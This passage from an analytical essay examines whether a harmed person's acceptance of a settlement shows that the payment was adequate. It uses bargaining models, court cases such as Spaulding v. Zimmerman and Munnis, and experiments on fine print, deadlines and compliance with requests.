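| The harmed party makes a single final demand | 71,830 | 71,830 |

Every figure in the table is below the 100,000 dollars that would fully compensate Rosa. Even if she could set the amount herself, she could get no more than 71,830 dollars, which is 28,170 short, because the payer would rather go to trial than pay more. An observer who knows these figures can therefore be sure that the payment was inadequate without knowing its amount, unless the payer had some reason to be generous.

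The settlement range can extend above the loss when the claim is strong and a trial would be expensive for the payer. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, gives an example in which the victim is certain to win 100,000 dollars at trial. A trial would cost her 60,000 and the injurer 65,000, so the range runs from 40,000 to 165,000. He assumes that they settle for 90,000, but she has already spent 45,000 on finding a lawyer and gathering facts, so she ends up with 45,000, less than half of her loss. Forbidding settlement would leave her even worse off. She would not bring the claim, because preparing it would cost 45,000 and a trial would bring her only 40,000 after trial costs.

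The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer to the question of how two people would divide such a range. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few assumptions about rational bargainers pick out a single agreement, the one that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. If the threshold is $a$, the payer's maximum is $b$ and the payment is $s$, the product is

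$$(s-a)(b-s)$$

which is largest halfway between them, at $s = (a+b)/2$. Each side then makes the same money profit. This is the equal split in the table.

Nash assumed that the two bargainers were equally skilled and fully knew each other's preferences. So Rosa gets 43,775 dollars only if she bargains as well as the insurer. Even then she gets 10,555 less than Helen, because each dollar her threshold is below Helen's lowers the midpoint by fifty cents. The equal split also assumes that each dollar in the range is worth about as much as the next, which is unlikely for someone short of cash. Rosa's first few thousand dollars above her threshold might pay the rent, while the last few thousand would go into savings. If the value she gets from her gain rises with its square root, the product is largest when she receives a third of the surplus instead of half, and the payment falls to about 34,400.

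A more important limitation here is that his paper considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, and a payer who has caused harm has already done that. The theory can still describe the bargaining that follows, but it has to start from Rosa's position after the harm, with a 100,000-dollar loss and an uncertain lawsuit. She and the payer divide equally only the gain from avoiding a trial. Nash called such agreements fair bargains, which might be an apt description if neither person had ever harmed the other.

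In their survey *Settlement*, the Vanderbilt University economists Daughety and Reinganum (2012) write that early models of settlement used Nash's approach and ignored the details of negotiation. Later models specify who makes offers and in what order, which can change the predicted payment a great deal. Many let one side make a single offer that the other must accept or refuse. In *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) defended leaving out the haggling on the grounds that any negotiation with a deadline ends with one last offer and one answer. If the payer makes that offer and knows Rosa's threshold, he has no reason to pay more than about $15,720. He would have paid up to $71,830, so he keeps the whole difference of $56,110.

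Who makes the last offer also determines who bears the cost of the trial that never takes place. Fiss claimed that a poor claimant is a victim of litigation costs even if she settles, because the payer can work out what a trial would cost her and reduce his offer by that amount. He is right if the payer makes the only offer. With an equal split, the payer's own costs push the other way. If both sides discount at the same rate and expect the same result in court, the payment is

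$$s = p\,d\,J + \frac{c_{\text{payer}} - c}{2}$$

so equal costs cancel out. Helen's costs are 5,000 dollars lower than the payer's, and she gets 2,500 more than the discounted value of her claim.

### Harmed parties with no usable claim

If the formula gives a negative number, the harmed party's threshold is zero, because she can drop her claim instead of paying to be rid of it. She will then accept any positive sum.

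Small losses often have this result. Shavell (2003) gave the example of a lawyer who charges 250 dollars an hour and needs 20 hours to start a suit. The bill would be 5,000 dollars, so someone who has lost 3,000 dollars has no reason to sue even if she is certain to win. In the main example, claiming costs 15,000 dollars, and a claim is worthless to Helen if the award would be less than about 28,900 dollars, and to Rosa if it would be less than about 48,800. If both had lost 40,000 dollars, Helen would refuse less than 5,700 and Rosa would accept any amount. A harmed party may also have no usable claim because the legal time limit has passed or the law does not recognise her kind of loss.

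In this situation, acceptance is no evidence that the payment was adequate. If Rosa's threshold is zero, she will accept $40,000, which would cover her loss, but she will also accept $40. She is equally likely to accept whether or not the payment is adequate, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

In Shavell's 2026 model, a victim whose trial would cost more than she could win has no credible threat to sue, so the injurer refuses to pay and she gets nothing. An injurer who does make an offer in such a case therefore has some motive other than fear of a lawsuit, such as guilt, concern for his reputation, or a rule that requires him to compensate people. Knowing the motive could help an observer predict the size of the payment. The harmed party would accept payment from either a guilty neighbour or a company seeking good publicity, but the neighbour may well try to cover the whole loss, while the company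 may not.

Cases approach this extreme gradually. If a person who lost 40,000 dollars would accept any offer of at least 500 dollars, her acceptance shows only that she was offered at least that much.

### What a refusal shows

The threshold also explains why a refusal can be better evidence than an acceptance. As long as a court would award no more than the harmed party lost, her threshold cannot be higher than her loss. If she cares only about money and refuses a final offer, the offer was below her threshold and therefore below her loss. Helen's refusal of 30,000 dollars would prove that it was not enough, but her acceptance of 40,000 would not prove that 40,000 covered her loss.

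Daughety and Reinganum's 2005 review describes a model, which the economist Lucian Bebchuk published in 1984, of how offers sort people in this way. The harmed party knows her loss and the payer knows only the range it might fall in. He makes one offer, and she accepts it or goes to court, where a judge would discover the true figure. A higher offer persuades more people to settle but also gives more to those who would have settled for less. If every loss in the range is equally likely, the payer does best by offering

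$$s^{*} = p\,L_{\min} + c_{\text{payer}}$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the smallest possible loss. Everyone with a loss up to $L_{\min} + (c + c_{\text{payer}})/p$ accepts.

Suppose that losses range from 50,000 to 150,000 dollars, with the same chance of winning and the same costs as before but no delay. The payer offers everyone 50,000 dollars. The 58 percent of people who lost up to about 108,300 dollars accept, and the rest go to court. The offer fully compensates only someone who lost 50,000 dollars, so it is too low for nearly everyone who accepts it as well as for everyone who refuses.

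Because of this sorting, comparing settlements with court awards can mislead. In this example, the average loss is about 79,200 dollars among those who accepted and 129,200 among those who refused. An auditor who took the trial cases as typical would conclude that the accepted payments were about 79,000 dollars too low on average, when they were about 29,000 too low. Trials are also rare. Shavell reports that about 90 percent of cases in American state courts and over 99 percent in federal courts end without one, though he warns that many of these were dropped, dismissed or transferred rather than settled. A claimant who refuses an offer as too low and later drops her case won't appear in any comparison with court awards.

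People sometimes refuse adequate offers too, often because they hope for more. When the harmed party names the price, her loss does not limit what she asks for. In a second model in the same review, she makes a single demand equal to the expected award plus the payer's trial costs. With a 60 percent chance of winning and costs of 20,000 dollars on the payer's side, someone who lost 40,000 would demand 44,000. If she then refused a counteroffer of 42,000, she would be turning down more than full compensation. The payer in this model rejects high demands more often than low ones, since otherwise every claimant would exaggerate. As a result, some cases go to trial even though neither side is being stubborn. Optimism can also lead to trial if a claimant expects a court to award far more than it would.

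Others refuse because taking the money would seem like a concession. Imagine a widow whose husband died in a factory accident. The company offers her enough to support her for life, and she refuses because she thinks accepting would mean agreeing that his death was nobody's fault. Her refusal isn't evidence that the sum was too small, since she might have refused ten times as much. It may show that no payment could be adequate for her, or only that she wanted an apology first, and someone would have to ask her to find out which.

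These exceptions make a refusal weaker evidence, but not useless. An observer can look for them, because a person holding out for more usually makes a counter-offer, and a person who refuses on principle usually says why. But people who accept too little because they have no better option have much less reason to explain their decision.

### Weak claims and weak claimants

A payer might reply that a low threshold often reflects the weakness of the claim rather than the weak position of the person making it. If Rosa has only a 60 percent chance of winning, she may not be owed anything, and it would be odd to expect the payer to pay 100,000 dollars for a case he might well win. On this view, her acceptance shows that she assessed her case realistically.

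The reply is partly right, but how far depends on why the chance is 60 percent. It may be unclear whether the payer was at fault. *Pre-Trial Bargaining and Litigation* (2000) proposes that a fair legal process would give a claimant full compensation if the defendant was at fault and otherwise nothing. By that standard, 60 of every 100 people in Rosa's position should receive 100,000 dollars and 40 should receive nothing. If all of them settle for 60,000 dollars, the total is correct, but 60 people are each 40,000 dollars short and the other 40 have received money that nobody owed them. Alternatively, the payer's fault may be certain, and the only doubt is whether Rosa can prove it now that a witness has moved away. Then all 100 should receive the full sum, and a discount for weak evidence is a loss to them. The payer often knows which situation applies when the harmed party does not.

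Even on the interpretation most favourable to the payer, the weakness of Rosa's claim explains only part of her low threshold. It justifies reducing 100,000 dollars to 60,000, and an ordinary allowance for three years' delay reduces that to 51,830. Her threshold is a further 36,110 dollars lower for reasons unrelated to the merits of her case. Claiming would cost her 15,000, and the other 21,110 is the difference between her threshold and Helen's.

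In the formula, a shortage of cash costs claimants more as their claims get stronger. If weak claims were the main explanation, the difference between rich and poor claimants should shrink instead. With a 95 percent chance of winning, Helen's threshold rises to about 67,100 dollars and Rosa's only to 33,600, so the gap between them widens from 21,110 to about 33,400. The payer's maximum is about 102,100, so full compensation is now within the bargaining range, but a payer who makes a single final offer can still settle with Rosa for a third of her loss.

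In Morta's case, the insurer's adjuster had acknowledged that the other driver was liable, so doubt about fault cannot explain the 1,000 dollars. The two sides disagreed about what the car was worth, and the adjuster, who had examined it, may have been closer to the truth than Morta was. That disagreement is a reason to get the car valued, but it does not support treating Morta's signature as a valuation.

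## What the harmed person did not know

Vicente Morta thought 1,000 dollars was too little for his car and his injuries, but when he signed he did not know about the brain injury that emerged later. Even with savings and no bills to pay, he would have judged the offer without taking that injury into account. In cases like his, the inference from acceptance to adequacy fails at its second premise, that the harmed party knew what the loss was and what they could claim for it.

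### Four gaps in knowledge

A harmed party may not know how badly she is hurt, as when Patty thinks her broken toe is only bruised. She may know the injury but not its future consequences, such as Patty's gangrene. She may know both and still not know the legal value of her claim, perhaps because nobody has told her that she can claim lost wages as well as her doctor's bill. The payer may also know something about any of these that he has not told her.

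Each gap in the harmed person's knowledge needs a different remedy. An X-ray on the day after the accident would have shown that Patty's toe was broken. A doctor examining her that day could not have known that gangrene would set in, but could have told her how often it does. A lawyer can estimate what a court would award. Information the payer is withholding may come out only if somebody asks him for it.

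Ignorance of the law can lower the minimum a claimant will accept even more than poverty does. Helen, the claimant with savings, should refuse anything below $36,830. But if she wrongly believes that a court would award $50,000 for her injury instead of $100,000, she will take anything above about $10,900, which is less than Rosa would accept while living on a credit card.

Santa Aponte, a legal secretary in New Jersey, had a lawyer and two medical reports when she agreed to accept $10,000 to settle a claim over a rear-end collision in February 1988. The reports described inflamed muscles in her neck and back and a probable bulging disc in her neck. Three days after settling, she went to her family doctor with worsening pain in her lower back and right leg, and within weeks a scan showed a herniated disc in her lower back. She had not yet signed a release or received any money, and the court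 let her out of the settlement. Judge Dreier (1989) explained in *Aponte v. Williard* that people who settle an injury claim do not know how the injury will progress, so each side relies on its "best estimate of the probabilities". Aponte's acceptance was some evidence of what she thought her claim for the known injuries was worth, but it was not evidence about the herniated disc, which nobody had found when she settled.

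### A hidden injury

An invented case can separate ignorance from the shortage of cash and the other pressures that lower a threshold. A delivery van knocks Joan off her bicycle and hurts her back. There is a 95 percent chance that she has a strain, which will cost her 5,000 dollars in all, and a 5 percent chance that she has spinal damage, which will cost her 200,000. Her expected loss, meaning the average over many people in her position, is

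$$0.95 \times 5{,}000 + 0.05 \times 200{,}000 = 14{,}750$$

The van's insurer offers Joan 15,000 dollars. Suppose a court would award her exactly what she loses, at once and at no cost, and that she does not mind risk. She accepts because the offer is more than the 14,750 dollars she expects a court to award.

If 100 people in Joan's position accept, about 95 receive 10,000 dollars more than they lost, and 5 receive 185,000 dollars less. Joan would have accepted in either case, so her acceptance does not help an observer tell which group she is in (the likelihood ratio is 1). This is true even though she reasoned perfectly and nobody hurried her.

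In one version of the story, nobody knows which injury Joan has. In the other, the insurer's doctor has a scan that shows the spinal damage, and the insurer does not tell her. She sees the same offer and signs the same paper in both. The table compares the 15,000 dollars with her loss if she has spinal damage.

| Standard for judging the payment | Nobody knows | The insurer holds the scan |
|---|---|---|
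| Expected loss, on what Joan knew at signing | 250 over | 250 over |
| Expected loss, on what both sides together knew at signing | 250 over | 185,000 short |
| Actual loss, in hindsight | 185,000 short | 185,000 short |

A case similar to the version with the scan happened in Minnesota. David Spaulding was 20 when a car crash in August 1956 crushed his chest. His own specialist took X-rays and reported that his heart and aorta were normal. The following February, a neurologist examined him at the defendants' request and found an aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta that might grow, burst and kill him. The neurologist could not say whether the accident had caused it. The defendants' lawyers knew of this report when they settled with David for 6,500 dollars in March, but did not mention it. As Justice Gallagher (1962) recounted in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, David learned of the aneurysm only in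 1959, when the army reserve required him to have a check-up, and he soon had surgery. The trial judge inferred that the defence must have known David would not have accepted the settlement if he had known about the aneurysm.

### Adequate at signing or in hindsight

There is a good case for judging a payment by what people could know when they agreed to it. An insurer that pays 15,000 dollars to each of 100 people like Joan pays 1.5 million dollars for 1.475 million dollars' worth of harm. If the five with spinal damage could later claim the rest of their losses while the other 95 each kept their extra 10,000 dollars, the insurer would pay about 2.4 million. It seems unfair to payers to revise only the payments that turned out to be too low.

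But full compensation depends on how each harmed person ends up, and the surplus paid to the other 95 doesn't help Joan if her spine is damaged. Taken literally, a no-one-worse-off rule also forbids leaving those five people 185,000 dollars short, however generous the average payment was.

The insurer could satisfy both standards by paying 5,000 dollars now and promising another 195,000 if spinal damage appears. This costs it 14,750 dollars on average, slightly less than the flat offer, and leaves nobody undercompensated. But the two sides may later disagree about whether the fall caused the damage. In David's case, the finding that the crash caused the aneurysm rested on one doctor's opinion, though nobody had contradicted him.

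Hindsight is the right test of whether Joan was fully compensated, because that depends on her actual loss, but whether the insurer offered a fair price for the risk depends on what was knowable at signing. An insurer that has seen the scan already knows that it is paying 15,000 dollars for a 200,000-dollar injury, so the payment is inadequate by either test. It looks generous only because Joan does not know how serious her injury is.

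Even when nobody knows, 15,000 dollars is enough only for someone who does not mind risk. Suppose that Joan's total wealth is 250,000 dollars and that the value she gets from money rises with its logarithm, so that losing half her wealth would be equally bad whether she was rich or poor. She would then need about 21,900 dollars to be as well off, on average, as if the van had missed her.

"Knowable" can also cover facts that neither side knew but either could have found out. Suppose a scan costs 500 dollars and the offer stays open while Joan has one. She can accept the 15,000 dollars if she has a strain and refuse it if she has spinal damage, which improves her average result by 5 percent of 185,000 dollars, or 9,250 dollars. If she skips the scan because she doesn't know that a sore back can hide something worse, her acceptance shows only what she would take for a sore back.

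### What an informed payer's offer reveals

If the payer knows more than Joan does, his offer is also evidence of what he knows, though so far she has treated it only as a sum of money. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) originally modelled a case in which the payer knows how likely a court is to hold him liable and the harmed party does not.

Suppose a woman has lost 100,000 dollars and the payer's chance of losing in court could be anything from 20 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. Only the payer knows the actual figure. A trial would cost him 20,000 dollars and her 15,000. If she makes a single final demand, her best choice is 85,000 dollars. The payer agrees only if his chance of losing is at least 65 percent, since otherwise a trial would cost him less. Before he answers, she estimates her chance of winning at 60 percent. If he agrees,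 she should raise her estimate to 82.5 percent, because only payers with weak defences accept, but by then she has already settled.

In other models, such as one that the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, the informed side makes the offer. In Joan's case, suppose now that a trial would cost each side 5,000 dollars and would reveal her injury. An insurer whose scan shows only a strain would lose 10,000 dollars at trial, counting its own costs, so it would never offer 15,000. If Joan knows that the insurer has a scan, she should infer from the generous-looking offer that she has spinal damage, and she should refuse it.

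An insurer that wanted to hide the damage would do better with a lower offer, such as 9,800 dollars, which an insurer with a harmless scan might also be willing to pay. If insurers made that offer whatever the scan showed, Joan could learn nothing about the scan from it. She would accept, because going to trial would gain her only 9,750 dollars on average.

The disguise works less well if Joan asks why the insurer has not shown her the scan. If the scan showed only a strain, the insurer could show it to her and settle for almost nothing, since a trial over a strain would cost her as much as she won. The insurer's failure to show it therefore suggests that her injury is worse. This inference holds only if Joan knows that there is a scan and insurers do not routinely withhold medical reports.

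The recipient usually does not know how much the payer has found out, but a quick offer may be a clue. Suppose that insurers make an offer within a week in 30 percent of cases where the injury is a strain, and in 90 percent of cases where they know of spinal damage. If they know about all the serious cases, a quick offer raises Joan's chance of spinal damage from 5 to about 14 percent and her expected loss to about 31,600 dollars, more than twice the 15,000 that looked slightly generous. These rates are invented, and a quick offer reveals nothing if the insurer makes one to everyone. Don's adjuster, who arrived the next day, may simply have been efficient. He had probably not seen an X-ray of Patty's toe, but he may well have known how often such bruises turn into something worse.

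A quick offer therefore gives the recipient reason to ask what the payer knows, and to get an examination before answering. In real disputes, people may never draw that inference. David's side had reason to ask for the neurologist's report, since the defendants had sent David to him only days before the settlement, but they did not get it. In a Canadian case, *Blackburn v. Eager*, the insurer received medical reports showing a more serious injury, did not disclose them, and pressed the claimant to sign a release, according to a later Nova Scotia judgment excerpted by the legal-research company Alexi.

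### People who feel bound anyway

Experiments on contracts suggest that many people who later learn they agreed to too little would not complain. These gaps would matter less if they did, because an overseer could then let acceptances stand and wait for complaints.

Many people do not know what they have signed. Woodstock Institute's *License to deceive* describes a survey in which an average of 67 percent of consumers admitted they had not read all the terms of contracts such as leases and car rentals. Records of actual behaviour can show even less reading. A study of software buyers found that only one or two in a thousand looked at the licence before buying. Public Citizen's *Important Roseanna Sommers study finds consumers don’t understand arbitration clauses* reports a survey of 1,071 American adults, over 97 percent of whom had an account with a company that sends disputes to binding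 arbitration instead of court. Most did not know they had agreed to this.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, studied what happens when people discover the terms later. In their first study, 57 laypeople from an online subject pool read about William, whose car dealer promised him a payment plan with no fees. The contract, which he signed without reading, imposed a $2.99 fee on every payment. Of the laypeople, 84 percent expected a court to make William pay and 62 percent thought he had consented to the fees, but only 32 percent thought it fair to charge him. Among 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools, 51 percent expected a court to make him pay and 38 percent thought he had consented.

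Three further studies asked participants what they would do in the consumer's place. Some read a version in which the seller lied and the contract did not mention the fee, while others read one in which the contract contradicted the same lie. The table shows how many said they would just pay.

| Study and scenario | Seller lied, contract silent | Seller lied, contract disclosed the fee |
|---|---|---|
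| Study 2, car loan (100 people) | 15% | 73% |
| Study 3, car loan (151 people) | 21% | 56% |
| Study 3, phone plan (same people) | 17% | 44% |
| Study 3, mortgage (same people) | 21% | 66% |
| Study 4, car loan (300 people) | 30% | 65% |

In Study 2, 57 percent of people whose contract did not mention the fee wanted to take legal action, compared with 10 percent of those whose contract disclosed it. Few people in the second group wanted to complain to the company or post a bad review either, although they could have done both without a winnable case.

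Study 3 also included a version in which the seller did not lie and the contract disclosed the fee. Participants rated how bound the consumer was to pay for the phone plan on a seven-point scale. They gave this version 4.83, compared with 4.90 when the seller lied but the contract disclosed the fee, and 2.14 when the seller lied and the contract did not mention it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that people attend to the written terms and largely ignore the deception. This is a fair summary of what participants believed, but it fits what they planned to do less well. For the phone plan, 52 percent of those whose seller had lied wanted to take some action, compared with 25 percent of those whose seller had not. In the other two scenarios, the lie made almost no difference to whether participants wanted to act.

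People who feel bound by an agreement are sometimes right about the law. The mortgage scenario came from a real case in which a federal appeals court ruled against the borrowers because they should have read the agreement.

The studies are also limited as evidence about compensation, because they asked people to imagine a dispute over fees, and nobody had suffered an injury or signed a release. The effect might be stronger with releases, because their purpose is to give up the claim. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a legal scholar and psychologist, found that most people regard consent to standard wording as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, according to an abstract that Public Citizen reprinted. A harmed party who haggled over the sum may therefore feel more bound than William did. But someone with a ruined back has much more reason to fight than someone paying $2.99 at a time. An earlier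 experiment by Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain, which was closer to injury claims, found that contract terms disclaiming liability for injuries made people reluctant to bring good claims, even when the terms were legally doubtful.

### Why later silence is weak evidence

Suppose that half of a payer's settlements were adequate, that people with adequate settlements never complain, and that the others behave as participants in Study 2 said they would. If no document tells people that they have given up their claims, 15 percent of those with inadequate settlements stay silent, so silence raises the probability that a settlement was adequate from 50 to 87 percent. If a document does tell them this, 73 percent stay silent, and silence raises the probability only to 58 percent.

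Even the 58 percent figure assumes that everyone discovers the shortfall. If half of them never do, it falls to 54 percent. David Spaulding did not complain for nearly two years because he did not know about his aneurysm, and an auditor reading his file in 1958 would have counted him as satisfied. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers acknowledge that participants may also have overstated how readily they would act. If so, silence in real cases is even weaker evidence.

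People who stay silent may still think they were treated unfairly. Most lay participants in the first study thought it was unfair to charge William the fees, but they also thought he would have to pay them.

### Whether independent advice closes the gaps

A payer might answer that these problems affect people who act alone, and that an acceptance is good evidence if the harmed party first consulted her own lawyer and doctor. This is mostly right about the legal value of a claim. If a lawyer tells Helen that a court would award 100,000 dollars rather than 50,000, her threshold more than triples. Even a little information can help. In Study 4, some participants read a short note saying that William might be able to escape the contract if he had relied on a deceptive statement. Only 26 percent of them would simply have paid, compared with 65 percent of those who read the same story without the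 note. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers warn that a public information campaign would probably do less, because the experiment told people the law at the moment they needed it. An adviser can also tell a client the law when she needs it.

Advice is less reliable about injuries. David had a lawyer and three doctors, and a judge approved his settlement. In 1959 his family doctor looked again at the X-rays from just after the crash, which had been in David's medical records all along, and saw the beginnings of the aneurysm. Another of his doctors had written to his lawyer on 1 March 1957 advising against settling for at least a year, in case unforeseen complications developed, but they settled four days later. Aponte also had a lawyer, who told the court that he would not have advised her to accept if he had known how serious her condition was.

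An adviser can learn what the payer knows only by asking, and the payer may not have to volunteer it. The trial judge in David's case thought that no rule obliged the defence to reveal the aneurysm during the negotiations. He also noted that David's lawyer had failed to use court procedures that could have revealed what the defence knew. An overseer therefore learns less from the fact that a harmed party had a lawyer than from whether the lawyer asked for the payer's medical reports and received them.

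Even a lawyer who got every figure right would tell Helen to accept 40,000 dollars if the insurer refused to offer more, and she would still be 60,000 dollars short.

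## Deadlines, distress and pressure to sign

A harmed party who knows exactly what she has lost may still have to answer before she has thought the offer through. The third premise in inferring adequacy from acceptance is that she had the time and freedom to judge the offer. A payer can restrict both, because he usually decides when to make the offer, how long it stays open and who delivers it.

### How an early offer works

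William Munnis had just checked in to a Chicago hotel. As he stepped out of the elevator, the operator started it downwards, and it carried him a floor and a half with his head and shoulders hanging in the gap. The next morning an insurance adjuster named Benson came to his hospital bed, and about an hour later Munnis had signed a release for 300 dollars.

In *Munnis v. Northern Hotel Co* (1925), the Illinois Appellate Court considered two accounts of the signing. Munnis testified that he had spent the night in pain and vomiting, and that he begged Benson to go away. He said he signed without reading, flat on his back with the papers on his chest, to get rid of Benson. Benson testified that he had asked whether Munnis would rather settle later, and that Munnis talked at length about his trip and seemed pleased with the money.

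An offer this early comes before anyone understands the injury. The doctor found cuts and bruises but no broken bones, and Munnis said Benson told him he would be out in a week or ten days. In fact, Munnis's pelvis was broken. One leg ended up shorter than the other, and he could not walk without crutches.

A deadline can let the payer profit from this kind of ignorance. Joan, the cyclist who may have spinal damage, gains 9,250 dollars on average if her insurer's 15,000-dollar offer stays open while she has a scan. If the offer expires today, the insurer keeps that money without changing its offer.

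An early deadline also leaves no time for advice. Munnis's father reached the hospital the day after the signing, and within a day or two the insurer got its draft (a kind of cheque) back uncashed.

Finally, the offer comes when pain, bills or grief are at their worst. Even on Benson's account, Munnis asked who would pay the doctor and the hospital, and Benson replied that the insurer would if Munnis settled. Bills make it harder to wait, so people will accept less. Pain and grief can instead stop a person from comparing the offer with anything. For example, a widow may sign in the week of the funeral just so that a visitor will leave.

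According to Munnis, Benson also said that he would not come back, and that Munnis would get nothing if he did not settle then. Such threats are often empty, because the insurer will face the same claim and legal costs next week, so it will have nearly the same reason to settle. Benson did come back, with a colleague, to press the returned draft on Munnis. But a man in a hospital bed cannot easily tell whether a deadline is real.

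The court cancelled the release on two separate grounds, that Munnis had been mistaken about his injuries and that he had been in no condition to deal with the adjuster on equal terms. The judges held the second even assuming that Benson's account was correct and that Munnis knew what he was doing. His nurse's testimony suggests that his signature was weak evidence about the amount. A few hours after Benson left, Munnis told her that he should have waited for his father. He did not say that he should have received more money, and he may not have formed any view of the sum.

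### Experiments on expiring offers

Most deadlines are milder than Benson's. A letter might say, for example, that the offer ends on Friday. Economists call offers that expire in this way "exploding" offers. Contrary to their expectation, Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) found in *Take it or leave it* that a tighter deadline made people less likely to accept.

In the first experiment, 209 people, mostly students, each completed 30 shopping tasks. In every task a computer turned over six cards one at a time, each showing a price for the same imaginary good, and participants kept whatever money they did not spend. Most prices stayed available to the end. In half the tasks, one of the first three cards showed a price, usually a low one, that expired when the next card appeared 4 or 12 seconds later. A second experiment, with 136 people, used five intervals.

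The table shows the estimated share of people who took the expiring price when taking it and waiting were worth the same on average. The last row is for the same choice presented as a lottery, with no time limit.

| Time to decide | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | – | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 55% | 52% |
| 8 seconds | – | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 69% | 70% |
| 18 seconds | – | 61% |
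| Lottery, no limit | 58% | 59% |

When people had two seconds to decide, many ran out of time, and the program recorded this as a refusal. Even excluding the tasks where time ran out, people generally accepted more often when they had longer to decide. Sugden told the University of East Anglia that firms benefit from time-limited offers mainly because customers cannot compare them with other offers, not because people choose less rationally under time pressure.

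His explanation applies to settlements better than the percentages do. A harmed party has no rival payers to visit, but a medical examination or a lawyer's estimate serves the same purpose, and a three-day deadline can rule out both. The effect of adding or removing a few seconds is harder to apply to settlements. Participants knew the odds, repeated the task many times and earned about ten pounds. They could also refuse by doing nothing, whereas Munnis testified that he tried to go back to sleep and Benson kept talking.

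Sugden and colleagues review earlier experiments, whose results conflict on whether deadlines attract people or put them off. Huck and Wallace (2015) found that shoppers were too ready to take an expiring first offer, though many seem not to have realised that the same shop might charge less on a second visit. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018) found that buyers took expiring offers less often than a computer program using the best strategy did, perhaps because people in a hurry avoid such offers.

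In the experiment most relevant to settlements (Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2011), people could accept an offer and then punish whoever had made it. They mostly punished those who had set deadlines. Someone can therefore accept an expiring offer and still resent it.

More time may lead people to accept worse offers. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) reviews experiments that varied how long the second player had to decide. In one, people with 20 seconds rejected low offers more often than people with 100 seconds. In another, a ten-minute wait made people more likely to accept low offers. The review also includes a conflicting result, in which people told to follow their gut feelings accepted more unfair offers than people told to think carefully.

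If harmed people behave like most of these players, a waiting period could lead them to accept more low offers. Patty might refuse the adjuster's fifty dollars on the first day and decide three weeks later that it is better than nothing. Her acceptance would then reflect a more careful judgement about her alternatives, but it would be no better evidence that fifty dollars covered her loss.

### Saying no to a person

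The shopping tasks involved no salesperson. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) reports an experiment on face-to-face requests. Experimenters asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and "check for some things". All but three students complied.

Another 100 students only imagined the request. Of these, 28 percent thought they would comply and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would. The students who had faced the request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others imagined they would feel, averaging 3.3 on a seven-point scale against 4.1.

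A second study tested the obvious remedy of telling people that they may refuse. About half of the 105 students who faced the request were told that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Compliance was 90 percent without this notice and 83 percent with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with only about 50 students in each group, the results are also compatible with the notice reducing compliance by as much as 20 percentage points.

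Of the people who received the notice, 81 percent understood that they could refuse without penalty. Sommers and Bohns argue that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information. Refusing a direct request suggests that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and many people would rather agree than cause that embarrassment.

The effect isn't limited to students. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search them or their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess how many had agreed, offering a dollar for a nearly exact answer, the average guess was about 65 percent. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns tested whether their findings held for other kinds of search and other groups, and about 95 percent of those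 who faced the request complied.

None of these figures estimates how many people would sign a release. The students had only seconds to respond and were not giving up any money. Someone with a claim worth thousands of dollars has more reason to resist, and a request is easier to refuse by letter than in person. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer people obeyed an experimenter on the telephone than one in the room.

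The gap between what observers expect people to do and what people actually do is more relevant. An overseer reading a settlement file is in much the same position as the students who only imagined the request, and may assume that anyone unhappy with the offer would have said so.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the overseer starts from even odds that a payment was adequate. She believes that people accept 95 percent of adequate offers and 28 percent of inadequate ones, so an acceptance raises her estimate to 77 percent. If people in fact accept 97 percent of inadequate offers when someone makes them in person, the acceptance is worthless as evidence and the estimate should stay at about 50 percent. (The 28 and 97 percent come from the phone study and serve only as an illustration.)

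### Rules that buy time

If the pressure is mainly social, a rule that lets people answer after the payer has left may do more than a line on the form about the right to refuse. The US *Older Workers Benefit Protection Act* created such a rule in 1990 for workers who waive age discrimination claims. Employers typically ask for these waivers along with a severance agreement. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, notes that most employees first see such an agreement when they lose their jobs.

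FindLaw's *New Guidance from the EEOC on Waiver of Rights and Claims* lists the main conditions for a waiver. The worker must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 if the employer makes the offer to a group. After signing, the worker has at least seven days to cancel, and the agreement takes effect only after that period ends. The employer must also advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer, and must pay something beyond what it already owes, so it cannot obtain the waiver just by paying the worker's final wages.

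A similar rule for injuries would have helped Munnis. With seven days to cancel, he could have returned the draft and kept his claim without going to court. With 21 days to consider, he would have been home from hospital for more than a week before he had to answer. The rule would not have helped David Spaulding, who learned of his aneurysm about two years after he settled, because a waiting period helps only with what a person can find out before it ends.

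Some American states have rules of this kind for injuries, which let people undo a release they signed within a set number of days of the accident. Counting from the accident protects people like Patty from an adjuster who comes the next day, but it helps less if he comes the day after the period ends and the toe still looks bruised.

Britain requires evidence, instead of a set number of days, before settlement of a claim for whiplash, a neck injury common in car accidents. Since 31 May 2021, section 6 of the *Civil Liability Act 2018* has barred a "regulated person", such as an insurer or a solicitor, from settling a whiplash claim, or making or inviting an offer to settle, "without first seeing appropriate evidence" of the injury. This guards against ignorance of the injury as well as haste, but it applies only to regulated people and firms, so a driver can still pay an injured person in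 cash at the roadside.

The ban can also leave a harmed party without legal help. Legal Futures' *Terminate your retainer if client accepts pre-med whiplash offer* reports barrister Nicholas Truelove's warning that a lawyer would have to stop acting for a client who insists on accepting an offer before the medical report. Someone who wants money quickly could then lose her lawyer just before she signs.

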